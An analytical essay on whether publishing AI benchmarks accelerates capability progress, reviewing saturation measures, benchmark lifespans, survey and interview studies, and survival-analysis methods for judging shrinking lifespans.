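# Whether releasing an AI benchmark speeds progress on the ability it measures: the evidence and how to judge it

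## What it means for a benchmark release to speed progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be exam questions, photographs to label or broken programs to repair. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives a system a software project in which some tests fail, and the system gets credit if its changes make those tests pass without breaking others. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. It means little unless it is compared with blind guessing, which gets 25% on four-option multiple choice, and with the human baseline, which is what people score on the same tasks. A score of 75% is strong if people score 60% but weak if they score 98%.

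*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of a benchmark that requires a community of researchers to take up the dataset and its metric as a shared way of comparing methods. Adoption is therefore separate from release, which is the date a benchmark's tasks or description become public. Some authors publish every question, while others describe the kind of task and keep the test questions private.

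The use of shared benchmarks goes back to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA paid for standard tests of speech recognition. Researchers could then make a change, check the score and keep whatever helped, a process called "hill climbing". In *Pre-read*, a university course note, Narayanan (2024) calls widely shared benchmarks a key to the field's rapid progress. If so, each new benchmark might speed up progress on whatever it measures. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI have argued over whether that is a reason not to build benchmarks.

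In a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" is expected value), Charlie_Guthmann weighed better forecasting, treaty verification and earlier warning of danger against faster AI development. One commenter, MichaelDickens, thought the speed-up was by far the biggest downside, because visible progress attracts investment and measurement helps companies learn to build stronger systems. Another, NickLaing, expected only a slight speed-up but still judged benchmarking probably harmful, doubting that a test result would ever serve as a warning. Commenters in an older thread, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, made the opposing case. One argued that developers already have enough benchmarks showing them where to improve, and another suggested that the big companies have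 plenty of internal ones, so publishing mostly informs everyone else.

People can also believe that benchmarks speed progress and still want them. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) asked 47 senior people working on AI risk about a plan by the funder Open Philanthropy to pay for better measurements of language models. Cotra told them to expect the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. Thirty replied; 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The survey collected informed opinions on whether better measurement is worth its downsides, but it didn't measure the speed-up.

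### The release effect

The release effect is the progress after a benchmark's release minus the progress there would have been over the same period without the release. Suppose the best score on a benchmark climbs 40 points in the year after publication. If it would have climbed 35 points anyway, the release effect is 5 points. The effect is hard to measure because researchers can observe the 40-point gain but have to estimate the 35-point one.

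Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that such questions are hard to study with data partly because they are counterfactual, and build a simulation instead. Their simulated companies shift research budgets toward whatever they believe benchmarks and customers reward. This is a sensible assumption, and the simulation can suggest how a release might matter, but it can't show that real companies respond that way.

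Judging a release's effect also requires describing what would have happened without it. A company might have written its own private test, or a rival group might have published something similar three months later. In either case, the release could have had very little effect even if every developer in the industry used the benchmark daily. Even if Narayanan is entirely right that shared benchmarks made the field what it is, one more benchmark could add almost nothing.

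Most released benchmarks may never be heavily used. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One recalled posting a benchmark online and presenting it at a conference, but never learning whether any model developer had adopted it. The average effect across all releases would include many like this one, so it could be much smaller than the average across famous benchmarks.

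### Scores, abilities and general capability

"Benchmarks speed up progress" can mean any of these:

- Scores on the benchmark rise faster.
- The ability that the benchmark is meant to measure rises faster.
- General capability, across many kinds of task, rises faster.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of problems in the style of a new geometry benchmark, and the model's score jumps. If the model is no better at geometry problems in other styles, only the score has improved. Its ability has improved too if it is better at all kinds of geometry. Even then, its overall capability may be about where it would have been without the benchmark, for example if the engineers who did the work came off a coding project. Overall capability improves only if the release brings in extra effort or if something learned on geometry helps with other tasks.

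People on the forum worry about general capability rather than a narrow skill such as geometry, but most of the available data are benchmark scores. Drawing conclusions about general capability from those scores takes two further steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### A scale for capability

Percentages are awkward for this work because they flatten out near 0% and 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing AI systems and benchmarks on one capability scale. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

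score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness, or how sharply scores climb as capability passes difficulty. The score is close to zero when C is far below D, 50% when they are equal, and close to 100% when C is far above D, which gives an S-shaped curve.

Converting scores to log-odds removes the bend. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). A system that scores 90% gets nine tasks right for each one wrong, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. In the formula above, the log-odds equal a(C − D), so steady growth in capability produces a straight line.

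Raw percentages can make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models had been growing by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a benchmark with a steepness of 4, chosen here only to give round numbers, that is 2.2 log-odds a year. The best score would then go from 1% to 10% to 50% to 90% to 99% in successive years. If the benchmark were released when the best score was 10%, that score would rise by 40 points over the next year, after rising by only 9 the year before, even though the pace of progress had not changed.

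Now suppose the release speeds up capability growth from 0.55 units a year to 0.65. If the best score starts at 10%, it reaches 60% after a year instead of 50%, and if it starts at 50%, it reaches 93% instead of 90%. The same effect on capability adds ten percentage points to the score in the first case and three in the second.

The formula runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing keeps scores on some benchmarks above 0%, and wrong answer keys keep scores on others below 100%. Its units are also a convention, which Ho and colleagues fixed by setting the difficulty of one language benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its steepness to one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warns that slopes and apparent speed-ups mean little when scores have no natural units. This scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Changing the units multiplies the rates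 of progress before and after a release by the same factor, so the comparison between them still holds, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can change it.

Ho and colleagues also assume that one number can describe a system, though they acknowledge this is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. These mismatches are useful here because if a company works hard on one benchmark, its models should score higher on it than their C predicts. However, a real strength in coding would have the same effect on SWE-bench Verified scores.

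### How a release could act

A benchmark can speed progress most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A benchmark already has tasks and a grader, so it can serve as a template for this training. In an early 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at firms that sell training environments (packaged tasks with graders). The coding environments they describe include tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, and one company's public list of bounties includes environments based on prominent benchmarks. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that people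 want good results at launch, so they design training that would help on the tests.

This is good evidence that benchmarks shape what companies train on, but weaker evidence that releasing one speeds progress, because coding is also a huge market. Companies would have paid for coding practice even without SWE-bench, and the demand that led them to buy it may also have led academics to write the benchmark.

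A benchmark release can also speed progress through competition over reported scores. Companies publish a table of results when they launch a model, and rivals' tables overlap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compiled a list of benchmarks that at least two of five recent launch reports had cited. The benchmarks in these tables change, so a new one can enter them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several models had passed 90%, and that recent reports favour newer and harder tests.

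In the economic model in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a laboratory puts in more effort where the benchmark gives more weight, where effort raises the score more easily, and where that effort takes fewer resources. Real laboratories can also raise their scores without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the published number even if all the variants are equally good.

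A release can also draw people and money to a problem. One doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that a public dataset attracts technical people to work on it, and a research team leader said that a paper won't get published if it fails to beat the benchmark. This could increase total research effort, or it could just as well draw researchers away from other topics, which helps the measured ability at the expense of something else.

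The remaining channel is copying. When developers use a common test, they can all see which method scored best and adopt it. A research engineer in the same study said that without benchmarks, a team with a new technique would have no feedback on how it compared with the best existing models. Copying looks like the channel most likely to produce gains beyond the benchmark, since a method that does best on one task may work on others, but the interviews don't trace any method from one developer to another.

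Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States in September 2024, finding them through professional networks, social media and referrals. The researchers labelled 16 passages in the transcripts as about finding a model's weaknesses and 14 as about working out what further training data it needed, so benchmark results were reaching the people who build models. One scientist described falling scores that led to debugging and late nights before a launch, but a software developer had seen benchmarks lead only to minor code changes, never to a launch decision. The study doesn't establish what any of these people would have done if a particular benchmark had not existed, and it predates much of the spending on training environments.

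The newer interviews by Li and colleagues suggest otherwise. Participants listed hill climbing among the intended uses of safety benchmarks, but those in industry said they relied on internal methods for their own safety evaluations, such as user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Five people is a very small sample, and companies gain less commercially from a high safety score than from a high coding score, so the interviews are probably weak evidence about capability benchmarks.

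### What can lie behind a rise in scores

When scores rise after a benchmark is released, part of the rise is not an effect of the release, because larger models, better training methods and more data would have produced it anyway.

When researchers shift effort to the ability a benchmark measures, that shift counts as part of the release's effect if the release caused it. The added effort can produce real gains in that ability. Whether AI becomes more capable overall depends on what the people and computers would otherwise have been doing.

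Benchmark-specific fitting raises the score without a matching gain on other tests of the same ability. A release can cause such fitting, but this counts as an effect on scores, not on ability. The same is true of contamination, in which the test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. Publishing the questions makes contamination easier, although a benchmark assembled from old public exams may have this problem before its release.

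The last factor is how benchmarks are selected. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that current systems fail, and readers tend to hear about benchmarks on which systems later scored well. Both tendencies affect which score trajectories people see, without changing what any AI system can do.

In the worked example, the score reached 60% when the background trend would have taken it to 50%. Faster growth in ability could explain the extra ten points, but so could training on well-chosen practice questions without any extra ability. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking, raises the same problem. He says that even simultaneous gains on two unrelated hidden tests might only mean that a company had happened to buy a training environment resembling one of them.

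## How saturation is measured, and what large surveys of benchmarks found

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling (the highest score a perfect system could get) and their scores no longer distinguish them. People who argue that releasing benchmarks speeds progress usually start with how fast benchmarks saturate. Researchers have measured saturation in at least three ways, which can give different results for the same benchmark.

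### Three definitions

The simplest definition counts a benchmark as saturated once a system beats the human baseline. This gives a clear date, but the date depends on which humans took the test. A set of physics questions might have a baseline of 30% with volunteers from the internet and 80% with physicists. A benchmark can also still measure progress after a system passes the baseline. If people score 60% and the best system scores 75%, better systems may still have 25 points to gain. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) don't use human baselines, partly because systems can keep improving after passing them and partly because many benchmarks have no baseline, or an unreliable one.

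Another way to measure saturation is to take the gap between the first published score and the ceiling, and calculate how much of it systems have closed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 38.8% in the original 2023 paper, and the best score that Akhtar and colleagues list is 87.7%. If the ceiling is 100%, systems have closed 48.9 of the 61.2 points, or 80% of the gap. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best score rose from 6.9% to 99.2%, which is 99% of the gap. The weakness of this measure is that nobody knows the ceiling of most benchmarks. If GPQA Diamond's were 90%, systems would have closed 96% of the gap instead of 80%.

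Akhtar and colleagues prefer to define saturation by statistical separation. They call a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are also approaching the ceiling. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, because a better kind of system might still score higher. On MATH-500, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions out of 500.

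The gap between first and fifth place matters to someone choosing between models, but it doesn't measure how far or how fast scores moved. Judging whether a benchmark's release sped up progress requires that information.

### Score trajectories up to 2021

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tracked how scores changed on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They took the results from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued AI papers and their scores. The results run from 2008 to mid-2021, before general-purpose chatbots took over the field.

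Only 1,935 of these benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so about half were hardly used. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. Popular datasets were more likely to have come with a dedicated public leaderboard. In a sample of 20 heavily used datasets, 7 had one, compared with none of 20 little-used datasets.

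Some of the apparent neglect is due to missing data. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers by hand and estimated that the website had captured about a third of record-setting results. Only 14 of the 365 had set a record, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Still, many benchmark developers have probably had the same experience as the one in Li and colleagues' interviews who never heard of anyone adopting the benchmark.

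For the benchmarks that people did use, Ott and colleagues needed a way to compare accuracy percentages with all the other metrics in the collection. They calculated the relative improvement, r, that each new record brought:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first result)

If a benchmark's successive records were 40%, 50%, 70% and 72%, the total gain would be 32 points, and the three steps would have relative improvements of 0.31, 0.63 and 0.06. A benchmark with records of 40%, 41%, 43% and 43.2% would have the same three relative improvements, although its total gain would be only 3.2 points. The formula therefore shows how the gain was divided among the steps, but not how large it was. It measures each step against what systems had achieved by the end of the data because Ott and colleagues had no reliable ceilings for most of the 3,765 benchmarks.

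The same applies to their best-known result. They took every trajectory with at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several metrics. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape. The largest group, with 460 trajectories, grew fairly steadily. Another 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

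Only about a third of these trajectories fit the common account, in which scores on a new benchmark rise quickly and then level off near the maximum. The figure is a useful correction to that account, but it has limitations. Ott and colleagues also resampled the curves to a common length, so an early plateau could come after four months on one benchmark and three years on another. The requirement of five record scores excludes the most dramatic cases, in which one system set the first score and the next nearly reached the maximum. A plateau also doesn't necessarily mean saturation. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes, which are that the technology stalled, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the maximum, and the curve has the same shape in each case.

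The survey doesn't separate the causes of the plateaus. If researchers' loss of interest was often the cause, that would suggest that attention had been driving the scores, as believers in a release effect would expect. The survey found that large gains came in unpredictable bursts, with a slight cluster in language around 2018 and 2019, which makes it hard to say how scores on a benchmark would have changed without its release.

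### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues developed a numerical measure of statistical separation. They began with 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring method and a usable leaderboard. A search of highly cited papers and some targeted additions, such as multilingual tests, brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, along with its five best scores.

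The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the amount of noise to expect in that gap. With s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth-best and n for the number of questions, the calculation is:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is a standard error, the typical size of the random variation in the gap. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, S falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and very highly saturated if S is at least 0.9.

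Suppose the top score on a 400-question benchmark is 0.92 and the fifth is 0.88, a difference of 16 questions. The numerator in the standard error formula is 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.179. Dividing this by √400, or 20, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.095. The gap of 0.04 is then 0.42 standard errors, and S is about 0.84, which counts as highly saturated. If the benchmark had 10,000 questions and the scores were the same, S would be about 0.41, which counts as moderate.

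Inside its square root, the textbook formula for a standard error divides by n, the number of questions, rather than by √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using n would have let the largest ones dominate. The choice is understandable, but it has a large effect. In the 400-question example, using n shrinks the standard error from 0.095 to 0.021, and S drops from 0.84 to about 0.03. In general, switching to n raises S to the power √n.

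Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks, using scores of models from 2025 and earlier. The last column below shows the results of their formula with n in place of √n.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
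| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, even though its first and fifth systems are 2.9 standard errors apart by the textbook formula, and statisticians usually treat anything above about 2 as a real difference. On any test with more than about 120 questions, two systems can differ by a conventionally significant margin and the benchmark can still pass the 0.7 threshold. With 10,000 questions, the gap can be almost six textbook standard errors. So "saturated" in this study often means that the leaders' scores are close together, even if the systems can still be told apart.

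The study's own robustness checks also show that the ranking of benchmarks by saturation is fairly trustworthy, while any count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how one sets up the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the raw number of questions, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. They note that most moves were between neighbouring bands, though MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each fall by three bands in the table above. Comparing the first and third systems instead of the first and fifth left 48.3% of benchmarks in the same band.

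### Low scores that count as saturated

The definition of saturation requires the top scores to be close together and near the benchmark's ceiling, but the index only tests whether they are close together. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each ceiling, so they used the best observed score, which always puts the best system at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, with a top score of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation but still count LiveBench as saturated.

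In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to more cases of this kind. Six of seven writing benchmarks were highly saturated, most of them with top scores well below the maximum. Two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, showed the same pattern. But the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar takes this as a sign that some tasks have a permanent limit, because the right answer depends on taste or on information the system never receives.

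That may well be true of writing, but the leading models can also have similar scores because they all lack the same ability for now. In their conference slides, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that can end with a technical breakthrough. Five scores from one point in time can't show whether the limit is permanent or temporary.

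### Which benchmarks were saturated

With those cautions, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, including 14 in the very high band. Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about which kinds would saturate faster. Four concerned how the benchmark was built:

- **Language.** English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9, and age seems to explain most of the difference.
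- **Authorship.** Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced ones were more saturated but also older. The five fully synthetic ones had low saturation but were too new to judge.
- **Answer format.** The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and the 31 with open-ended answers were about equally saturated.
- **Templates.** The 14 benchmarks that generate questions from a template did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10).

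The remaining two hypotheses are more relevant to whether releasing a benchmark speeds progress. One was that older and more widely adopted benchmarks would saturate faster. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant, and with about 20 benchmarks in each age group, a 12-point gap could easily be chance.

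More-cited benchmarks also tended to be more saturated, but the link weakened once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for the benchmarks' age. After that, saturation had no statistically significant correlation with citations (0.22, p = 0.12), the growth rate of citations (0.13, p = 0.37) or the number of developers' reports that included the benchmark (0.05, p = 0.73).

The last hypothesis was that benchmarks with public questions would saturate faster than those with private ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference.

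They then put all the properties into one regression, a model that estimates the contribution of each while holding the others fixed. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounted for 88% of the variation in S, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it had around 20 terms and only 60 benchmarks to explain. The finding on test size also follows partly from how the index is calculated. As the worked example showed, a larger n produces a smaller S for any given pair of top scores, so larger tests would score as less saturated even if size had no effect on how systems performed. Rerunning the regression on the raw gap between the scores, which is calculated without n, would be a fairer check.

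### What the results imply about a release effect

If releasing a benchmark sets off years of work aimed at it, older benchmarks should be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues favour this explanation. They think developers' repeated optimization against a fixed target brings the top models' scores closer together, and in the slides Akhtar and Reuel attribute this convergence to cumulative exposure. But older benchmarks have also had more years of general progress, which would raise S even if no developer had ever targeted them.

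The capability formula from Ho and colleagues makes this easy to check. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a steepness of 4, and the best system stays 0.1 units of capability ahead of the fifth-best. When the two systems score 55% and 45%, S is 0.53. After two years at the pace of progress they measured, the scores are 99.0% and 98.5%, and S is 0.97. S rises even though nobody targeted the benchmark and both the pace of progress and the leader's advantage in capability stayed constant. A benchmark's years of exposure are also years of background progress, so either could explain the age result, even if that result were solid.

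The adoption results are more informative, because benchmarks of the same age can receive very different amounts of attention. If attention greatly sped up progress, we would expect popular benchmarks to be more saturated than less popular ones of the same age. The study didn't find that, which is some evidence against a large effect of extra popularity.

But this is weak evidence. With 50 to 60 benchmarks, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The selection rule also removed most of the benchmarks that developers ignored, which would have made the best comparison. Developers also stop reporting a benchmark once it no longer separates their models, as recent launch reports have done with MMLU. That would lower the number of reports for the benchmarks that saturated fastest, which could hide a real link.

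S is also a poor measure for this purpose because it describes how close the leading scores are to each other on one date, while the hypotheses are about which benchmarks saturate faster. Two benchmarks with the same current scores and the same number of questions get the same S, even if one took six months to reach those scores and the other took six years. Targeted effort can even lower S. If five companies are tied at 80% on a 400-question benchmark, S is 1. If one of them then trains hard for the benchmark and reaches 90%, S falls to 0.45, and the benchmark counts as only moderately saturated even though the top score has risen.

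The privacy result is only weak evidence that leaked test questions aren't the main reason for saturation, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so if privacy made no difference, there would still be roughly a 7% chance that none of the four private ones were. Even if none of them had been saturated, a simple count of saturated benchmarks would not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Keeping the questions private also doesn't prevent most of the ways a release could speed progress, including training on similar problems.

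## Whether benchmarks last less long than they used to

A benchmark's lifespan is the time from its release to its saturation. Recent benchmarks seem to saturate much sooner than the oldest ones did, but it is far less clear that lifespans have kept shrinking since about 2018. People often say that lifespans have shrunk from decades to years, and lately to months, and some of them take this as evidence that releasing a benchmark speeds progress. However, lifespans could shrink for reasons unrelated to releases.

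### Where the claim comes from

The best-known evidence is a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a platform where people write questions to fool current models. The chart sets each benchmark's first score at −1 and the human baseline at 0, so systems match people where a benchmark's curve reaches 0. Older benchmarks took decades to reach 0, while newer ones took a few years. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, saturated within a year.

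Kiela and three co-authors redrew the chart in 2023 for the company Contextual AI and gave the formula behind it:

scaled score = (score − human baseline) / |first score − human baseline|

The scale puts the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark at −1 and the human score at 0. If those scores are 50% and 90%, a later system that scores 80% is at −0.25. This lets very different benchmarks share a chart, but it hides the size of each benchmark's initial gap. A benchmark that starts 5 points below people and one that starts 50 points below both begin at −1, but at the same pace of progress the first will usually cross 0 sooner.

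The 2023 version also added newer language benchmarks, and their curves were slightly less steep than those of GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. Contextual AI attributed this to much harder tests and to the new practice of giving models few or no worked examples. The long decline in how long benchmarks last had therefore paused by 2023, even in the series that made the claim famous.

Later statements are stronger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. Alongside this claim, it cites a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best score on that test was still only 44.7% in April 2026, over a year after its release. The same *AI Index* chapter also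 puts the useful life of harder tests at "only a few years". Epoch AI mentions in passing that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Some of the newest cases are more extreme. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the co-founder of the security firm Armadin as saying that its AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Four weeks seems to be how long the work took Armadin. It doesn't measure how long the benchmarks lasted, since some of them could have been public for years.

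The other case comes from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the system completes half the time. METR published a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) at the end of January, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, solved more than 80% of the tasks, according to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model failed too few tasks.

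### Eleven benchmarks and their dates

The table below compares these cases with others. The date for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about an earlier edition of the survey. The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the next year. The early result for GPQA Diamond is the score for Claude 2, a model from July 2023, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*.

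| Benchmark | Released | Early result | Saturated | Definition used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | Below human baseline | 2022 | Best score stopped rising | Stanford HAI |
| GLUE | 2018 | Below human baseline | Within a year | Human baseline | Kiela and colleagues |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Below human baseline | By April 2021 | Human baseline | Kiela and colleagues |
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | 2024 | Leading systems between 88% and a ceiling of about 93% | Lee |
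| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 35% | 2025 | Human baseline, reached or nearly reached | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 2024 | GPT-4o 9 points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo | By early 2026 | Top 15 systems within about 4 points | Stanford HAI |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 2024 | About 12% | Not by early 2026 (66.3%) | Human baseline of about 72% | Stanford HAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | About 60% of human baseline | Not by the end of 2025 (close to 100% of it) | Human baseline | Stanford HAI |
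| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2024 | 2% | Not by August 2025 (27%) | Ceiling | Epoch AI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 13.4% | Not by April 2026 (44.7%) | Ceiling | Lee |
| METR's task suite 1.1 | January 2026 | Horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes | Nearly, by February 2026 | Too few tasks that the best system fails | METR |

Most of the apparent drop in lifespans, from 13 years to a few weeks, comes from the first and last rows. The lifespans between them show little trend, since GLUE lasted a year, MMLU about four and GPQA Diamond about two.

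The table's two extreme rows, ImageNet and METR's tasks, are also questionable. The date given for ImageNet is the year its scores stopped rising, years after systems passed the human baseline. METR's January 2026 suite extended one from March 2025, and counting from the earlier suite gives the tasks a lifespan of 11 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month before the earlier suite, averaged 60% on it in Epoch AI's copy of the results.

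The definition of saturation can matter as much as the date. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, and the best score in early 2026 was 91.2%. If a benchmark is saturated when the best score gets within two points of where it later levels off, MMLU-Pro lasted about six months. A definition that requires 15 systems to have similar scores gives a much longer lifespan. In the SWE-bench Verified row, "close to 100%" must mean a share of the human baseline rather than of the tasks solved, because Stanford HAI also lists a score of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

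A human baseline that is easy to beat ends a benchmark's lifespan early. Kiela and colleagues point out that the systems that beat people on language benchmarks did so by narrow criteria and still failed simple challenge questions.

### Different starting points

Benchmarks also differ in how hard they are for the systems available at release. The best early score was about 12% on OSWorld and 2% on FrontierMath. In log-odds, those scores are −2.0 and −3.9, and 90% is 2.2. If log-odds rose at the same rate on both benchmarks, FrontierMath would take about 45% longer to reach 90%.

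It may be getting harder to build benchmarks that AI systems will take a long time to master. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long its tasks take people. By Lee's calculation, timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and experienced programmers might have to quit their jobs to take part. If developers can't afford tasks far beyond current systems, new benchmarks won't last as long, even if AI progresses no faster than before.

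### How constant lifespans can appear to shrink

A more basic problem with any list of saturated benchmarks is that it can include a recent benchmark only if that benchmark saturated quickly. A 2024 benchmark that takes seven years to saturate won't appear on the list until 2031.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. At the start of every second year from 2016 to 2024, researchers release four benchmarks, which last one, three, five and seven years. The average lifespan is four years in every batch, so nothing changes over time. At the start of 2026, someone lists the benchmarks that have saturated so far and averages their lifespans:

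| Year of release | Saturated by 2026 | Average lifespan of those (years) | True average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2018 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 3 of 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 |

The list shows lifespans falling by three quarters in six years, although nothing has happened.

Comparing only famous benchmarks probably makes the bias worse. Ott and colleagues found that about half of benchmarks are barely used, and tables of lifespans leave those out. A new benchmark can become famous because systems beat it quickly, while an older one has had time to become famous for other reasons.

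### Counting the benchmarks that have not saturated

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Leaving those patients out would make the treatment look worse than it is. Survival analysis includes them and records that each one lived at least until the trial ended.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works through the ages at which benchmarks saturate. At each age, it takes the benchmarks that reached that age unsaturated and calculates the share that survived it. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion that last beyond any age t:

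S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of benchmarks observed up to age i that had not saturated earlier, and dᵢ is the number that saturate at age i. (This S is unrelated to Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index.) In the invented example, all 20 benchmarks reach age one, and 5 saturate then. Only 12 reach age three unsaturated, because 5 have already saturated and the remaining 3 from 2024 are only two years old.

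| Age (years) | Reached this age unsaturated | Saturated at this age | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 25% |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

These are the true proportions and give the true average of four years. To find out whether lifespans are changing, one would estimate them separately for each release period and compare benchmarks at the same age. In the example, a quarter of every batch saturates in its first year, so the apparent decline disappears.

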